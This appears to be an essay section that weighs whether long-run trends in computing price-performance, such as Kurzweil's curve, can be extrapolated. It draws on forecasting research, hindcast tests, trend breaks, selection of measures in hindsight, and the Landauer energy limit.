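Kurzweil's formula has done badly since 2000, but a forecaster could drop it and still extrapolate the curve. They could argue that computing has become cheaper over the whole period for which anyone has plotted it, so it will probably continue to. The strength of this argument depends on how much a longer record improves a forecast, which researchers have tested on dozens of technologies.

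### The case for trusting the curve

Jurvetson (2009), in *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology*, called Kurzweil's chart the most important graph in the technology business. He said that the Great Depression, the other recessions and both world wars had "no meaningful impact" on it, and concluded that innovation does not depend on the economy. If neither shocks of that size nor four changes of technology could bend the curve, anyone who expects it to bend in the next ten years needs a specific reason.

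People who predicted that growth would end also have a poor record. The industry's 2001 roadmap and Kurzweil himself gave dates by which known techniques were expected to reach their limits, but chip makers were still adding components after those dates. A commenter on *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* wrote that people who see no way to improve computing per dollar "have historically always been wrong".

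Forecasters have made the same mistake about other technologies. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, describes a comparison of expert judgments and trend-based models on six energy technologies. All the methods tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay about trends in AI, defends extrapolation even for people who don't know what drives a trend. It argues that their default should be Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. In its simplest version, a trend that has lasted A years has a t/(A + t) chance of ending within the next t years. If computing's rapid growth began in 1890, it is 136 years old and has a 13 percent chance of ending in the next twenty years. If it began in 1944, it is 82 years old and the chance is 20 percent. So even when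 the forecast depends on the trend's age, the disputed half-century changes it only modestly.

The point about wars and the Depression is weaker than it sounds. Kurzweil's list has no machine dated between 1911 and 1919 or between 1928 and 1939, so his chart could not show a standstill during the First World War or the Depression even if one had occurred. The Second World War probably did affect the curve, because wartime funding paid for ENIAC.

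### What a longer record adds

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift. If y is the natural logarithm of the cost, then each year:

y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + n

Here μ is the drift, the average yearly change, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. The random shock n averages zero and has a standard deviation of K. In a random walk, costs carry on from wherever the last shock left them, so forecast errors build up over time. A forecaster who fits a straight line assumes instead that costs return to the line after a bad year.

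To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond start from the latest cost and add τ times the average yearly change over the last m years. That average depends only on the first and last costs in the record, because the costs in between cancel out. A tenfold error in the first machine's cost would shift the estimated rate by 46 percentage points a year in a five-year record, but by only 1.7 points in a 135-year one.

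The variance of the forecast error is:

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from the τ shocks that haven't happened yet, whose variances add up. The τ²/m term comes from not knowing the true drift. The drift estimated by averaging over m years has a variance of K²/m, and multiplying the drift by τ multiplies its variance by τ². A longer record shrinks only the τ²/m term.

The price of a transistor is a good example because it is closely related to the cost of computing. Farmer and Lafond estimate a drift of −0.50 and a K of 0.24 from 38 years of data. At that drift, y should fall by 5 in ten years, making transistors about 148 times cheaper. The next table applies the formula to records of different lengths, assuming the same drift and volatility in each. The ranges also allow for error in estimating K from the same record.

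| Length of record | τ + τ²/m | How much cheaper after ten years (95 percent range) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 30 | 4 to 5,700 times |
| 20 years | 15 | 21 to 1,000 times |
| 80 years | 11.3 | 30 to 740 times |
| 135 years | 10.7 | 31 to 700 times |
| Infinitely long | 10 | 34 to 660 times |

Lengthening a record from 5 years to 20 helps extrapolation enormously, but lengthening it from 80 years to 135, by starting in 1890 instead of the mid-1940s, hardly helps at all. The formula also favors the longer record by assuming that the early data are as good as the later data. Kurzweil similarly recommends studying the last twenty years for clues about the next ten, according to the Long Now Foundation (2005).

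### Testing the rule on past data

Farmer and Lafond tested their method by hindcasting. They used only the data available by some past year to forecast later costs, then checked the forecasts against the actual costs. They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, including chemicals, solar panels, beer and computer memory, with m set to 5 and horizons of up to 20 years.

The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice the predicted size. This seems to be because shocks partly carry over from one year to the next. When Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the predicted errors matched the real ones well. The same correction widens the 80-year range in the transistor example from 30–740 times to 17–1,300 times. There was also some evidence that progress was slower than forecast at horizons beyond eleven years.

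Farmer and Lafond then varied the length of the record. Errors fell steadily as it grew from 4 to 16 years, which suggests that forecasters should use all the data they have. But few of the series were much longer than that, and only five technologies had enough data to test a 35-year record, so nobody has shown that a hundred years of data beats forty. Farmer and Lafond also note that studies of computing over long spans find accelerating growth, and suggest that Moore's law may hold only as an approximation over 50 years or less.

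Their choice of technologies also made the task easier. They began with 66 and dropped 13 that had shown no statistically significant improvement, among them crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. This was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster in the past would not have known which ones would keep improving. The results are therefore better evidence of how fast progress will be than of whether it will continue.

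*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used hindcasting to compare forecasting rules for 62 technologies. Wright's law, which ties cost to cumulative production, gave the best forecasts. Moore's law, in the general sense that costs fall exponentially with time, was close behind.

The two rules did about equally well because production of nearly every technology grew roughly exponentially, which makes the rules hard to tell apart. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when one rule's forecast is wrong, the other's is usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

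Moore's law extrapolates progress over time. It has mostly worked while output was growing fast, so its success is weak evidence about what would happen if output stopped growing. Companies have recently been buying far more AI chips each year. If they stopped increasing their purchases, Wright's law would predict a slowdown and Moore's law would not.

Nagy and colleagues also tested a rule proposed by Nordhaus, which combines the effects of time and production. It fitted past data well but gave such large and inconsistent errors on new data that they dropped it from the final comparison. They consider this a sign of overfitting, in which a formula's extra flexibility makes it match chance features of past data.

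### What happens after a break

All of this assumes that the drift stays the same. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* dates a large break in the trend to the mid-1940s, and a careful forecaster in 1940 would have had no warning of it.

Suppose this forecaster had forty years of data showing costs falling by 0.6 percent a year. Farmer and Lafond found that slowly improving technologies also tend to have small shocks, and their fitted line gives a K of about 0.025 for a drift that slow. The formula would then have predicted that the cost in 1960 would be between 16 percent higher and a third lower than in 1940. By Nordhaus's regression, it fell nearly 800-fold. Even with the transistor's much larger K of 0.24, the error would still have been about five standard deviations.

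Twenty years later, the long record would have been worse than a short one:

| Forecast made in 1960 for 1970 | Yearly fall in cost (logarithmic) | Ten-year improvement |
|---|---|---|
| From the record since 1900 | 11.5% | 3-fold |
| From the record since 1945 | 44% | 83-fold |
| What followed, by Nordhaus's regression | 39% | 51-fold |

The extra 45 years of data came from a process that had ended. Old data help a forecast a little if the growth rate has stayed constant, but can make it much worse if the rate has changed.

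This counts against using the years before 1944 to forecast fast growth, but it doesn't support a forecast of slow growth either. The forecaster of 1940 predicted too little growth. Nordhaus's regression has another break of similar size in 1985, also an acceleration. So growth in computing has sped up sharply and unexpectedly twice in about a century, and Coyle and Hampton found that it slowed for ordinary processors after 2005.

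Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that trends sometimes break, but reply that their hindcasts include several breaks, which were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts. That is a good reply for ordinary changes of pace. But most of their series have only 15 or 20 yearly figures, so they are unlikely to include a break like the one around 1944.

### Only four changes of technology

Kurzweil's chart has 49 machines and Moravec's has 150. That many machines help to measure growth within each technology, but they are weak evidence about whether the next technology will arrive on time. Each change of technology is only one case for judging that. Kurzweil has four such changes, and adding more transistor computers to his chart would not increase that number.

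Four successes don't prove much on their own. If each change had only a 47 percent chance of keeping growth on track, four in a row would still happen about one time in twenty. Starting the record in the mid-1940s leaves only the last two changes, and both would succeed about one time in twenty even if each had only a 22 percent chance. People are also more likely to draw a chart like Kurzweil's after the changes have succeeded.

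Kurzweil's supporters can reply that engineers don't choose new technologies at random, because they know something about the candidates. A company that sees its chips reaching a limit also has good reason to pay for alternatives. Kurzweil himself points to other measures, such as communication speeds and magnetic storage, where he sees growth slow as one technology runs out and speed up again with the next. These cases add evidence, but less than the same number of unrelated cases would. Farmer and Lafond note that hard drives depend on different physics from transistors, but the two technologies are closely coupled because computers need both.

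The number of changes also depends on what counts as a new technology. Kurzweil treats every integrated circuit since 1958 as one technology. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* describes graphics chips as a separate paradigm, which would make the move from ordinary processors to graphics chips a fifth success. But if each new chip design counts as a new technology, chip makers have also had many failures, including designs that never caught on.

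We can't settle this from the 62 technologies that Nagy and colleagues studied, because the records run from 10 to 39 years and the researchers included a technology only if its unit of output stayed the same throughout. These records are mostly evidence that costs fall steadily while people keep making the same kind of product.

### Choosing the measure in hindsight

In 1960, someone looking for a long exponential trend might well have chosen vehicle speed. The Technium, a website on technology, reproduces a slide on which the top speed of human vehicles rises steadily for about two centuries, at a "Kurzweilian rate", and then levels off. That record was longer than Kurzweil's and covered several changes of technology.

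Airliners show the same levelling off. *Why Don't Planes Obey Moore's Law?* (McLellan 2017) gives a top speed of 607 miles an hour for the Boeing 707 of 1958 and 593 for the much newer Boeing 787. Progress in land speed records was more uneven. According to AI Impacts, it plateaued for 12 years from 1909, 24 years from 1939 and 27 years from 1970, which together make up 63 of the 99 years from 1898 to 1997. A trend with a long record can still plateau, though progress sometimes resumes.

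Computing has failed trends of its own. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that "every aspect of information and information technology" was growing exponentially. Rieber (2014), in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, checked several of these aspects:

- Kurzweil's 2005 book included a projection of processor clock speeds to 2016, taken from an industry roadmap. Real speeds fell far short of it, because their exponential growth had stopped in 2004.
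- The capacity of memory chips grew fourfold every three years for about two decades, then doubled every two years from 1998, and doubled only once between 2006 and 2010.
- Hard drives became cheaper per gigabyte for about thirty years. Then floods in Thailand damaged factories in October 2011, and prices rose. They had still not returned to their old rate of decline when Rieber wrote.

The hard drives are also a counterexample to Jurvetson's claim that outside events don't affect such curves. Computations per dollar were still growing exponentially in Rieber's data, so a writer who wanted an unbroken record could have chosen that measure and left out the others. *Nothing Lasts Forever* (2011) compares computing with the years when pilots set new speed records annually. When a trend reaches a physical or economic limit, engineers turn to improving something else, so some measure will nearly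 always still be growing fast, and people will tend to chart that one.

Buyers care about computing per dollar, and Kurzweil had committed himself to that measure by 1999, so he could not have picked it because of what happened afterwards. The years since then are therefore a fair test of the measure, and computing per dollar did keep growing, though more slowly than his formula required. The years before 1999 don't provide the same test, because he already knew how they had turned out when he chose what to plot.

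### The energy needed to erase a bit

Every trend in a physical quantity eventually meets a physical limit. For computing, the best-known one comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who showed that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of energy as heat:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. A commenter on the forum post suggested a practical minimum of 100 × k × T, which is about 4 × 10^-19 joules.

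Today's chips still use far more energy than either minimum. Nvidia's RTX 4090 draws up to 450 watts and does 661 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so each operation takes about 7 × 10^-13 joules. If an operation erases roughly 1,000 bits, which is only a guess, the card uses about 1,600 times the practical minimum and 240,000 times Landauer's minimum. If efficiency doubled every 1.7 years, as performance per dollar has recently, chips would reach the practical minimum in about 18 years and Landauer's in about 30.

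The limit applies to energy and only indirectly to price, but cheaper chips can reduce the cost of computing only so far. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, running the RTX 4090 at full power for four years costs about $1,580, almost the same as its $1,600 price. Even a free card would therefore cut the total cost by only about half. Large further gains have to come from using less energy or from cheaper electricity.

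Engineers might get around Landauer's limit with reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits by keeping enough information to run each step backward. The same commenter pointed out that this takes more operations and more space. A colder machine would also need less energy per bit, but cooling takes energy too.

Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that, according to his models, computing would not approach the limits of matter and energy this century. This is hard to reconcile with his formula, which gives about 2 × 10^58 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2100. If each calculation erased one bit at room temperature, the machine would need about 170 billion times the power output of the Sun. He may expect nearly all computing to be reversible by then, but if it isn't, the formula has to fail well before 2100.

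Growth at a constant rate would also reach Landauer's limit, but later. If the computing power that $1,000 (in 1998 dollars) buys grew by 49 percent a year from its 2025 level until 2100, a machine at that price would then need about 7 megawatts under the same assumption, roughly what several thousand homes use. The limit therefore does not rule out another ten years of rapid growth, but a forecast for the rest of the century needs an explanation of how machines will avoid it.

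### Direction, rate and acceleration

When forecasters say that a trend will continue, they may mean only that computing will get cheaper, or that it will get cheaper at about the same rate, or that the rate itself will keep rising.

The evidence that computing will keep getting cheaper is strong. Coyle and Hampton found that the computing a dollar buys in graphics chips grew by only 21 percent a year from 2015 to 2022, but even at that slow pace the expected gain over ten years is nearly sevenfold. Assuming the transistor's volatility and an 80-year record, Farmer and Lafond's formula gives about a 1 percent chance that computing will be no cheaper after ten years, or 4 percent if shocks carry over from year to year. The formula does not cover every risk, such as a war that destroys the main chip factories.

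Forecasting the rate requires much more. At 21 percent a year, computing becomes 7 times cheaper in a decade. At 49 percent, the rate from 2023 to 2025, it becomes 54 times cheaper. A forecaster has to decide which recent years are typical, and the record from 1890 to 1944 doesn't help with that. Even if the forecaster knew the true average rate, future shocks alone would leave the forecast uncertain by a factor of about four in either direction.

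Acceleration is harder still, because a forecaster has to estimate how fast the rate is changing as well as the rate itself. Suppose the yearly fall in cost follows a straight line over time instead of staying constant. By the standard regression formula, the variance then has a third term:

K² × [τ + τ²/m + 3τ²(m + τ)²/(m(m² − 1))]

For a ten-year forecast from twenty years of transistor data, the 95 percent range widens from a factor of 7 on either side to a factor of 34. With 80 years of data, it widens only from 5 to 6.8, and 135 years would reduce the 6.8 to 5.6. A long record is therefore most valuable to someone like Kurzweil, who predicts acceleration. But the oldest part of his record is the least reliable, and Nordhaus's figures place it before a break.

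The formula also assumes that the forecaster has chosen the right kind of curve. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* tried several accelerating curves that lay close together over the years with data but "diverge wildly" when extended by a few decades.

In 1961, the writer G. Harry Stine extended an accelerating curve of vehicle speeds. According to *PREDICTION*, a 1996 mailing-list post, he concluded that manned vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982". *STINE*, another post, includes a fuller quotation in which he worried that he was being too cautious: "It may be sooner." A prediction that vehicles would get only somewhat faster would have been much more accurate.
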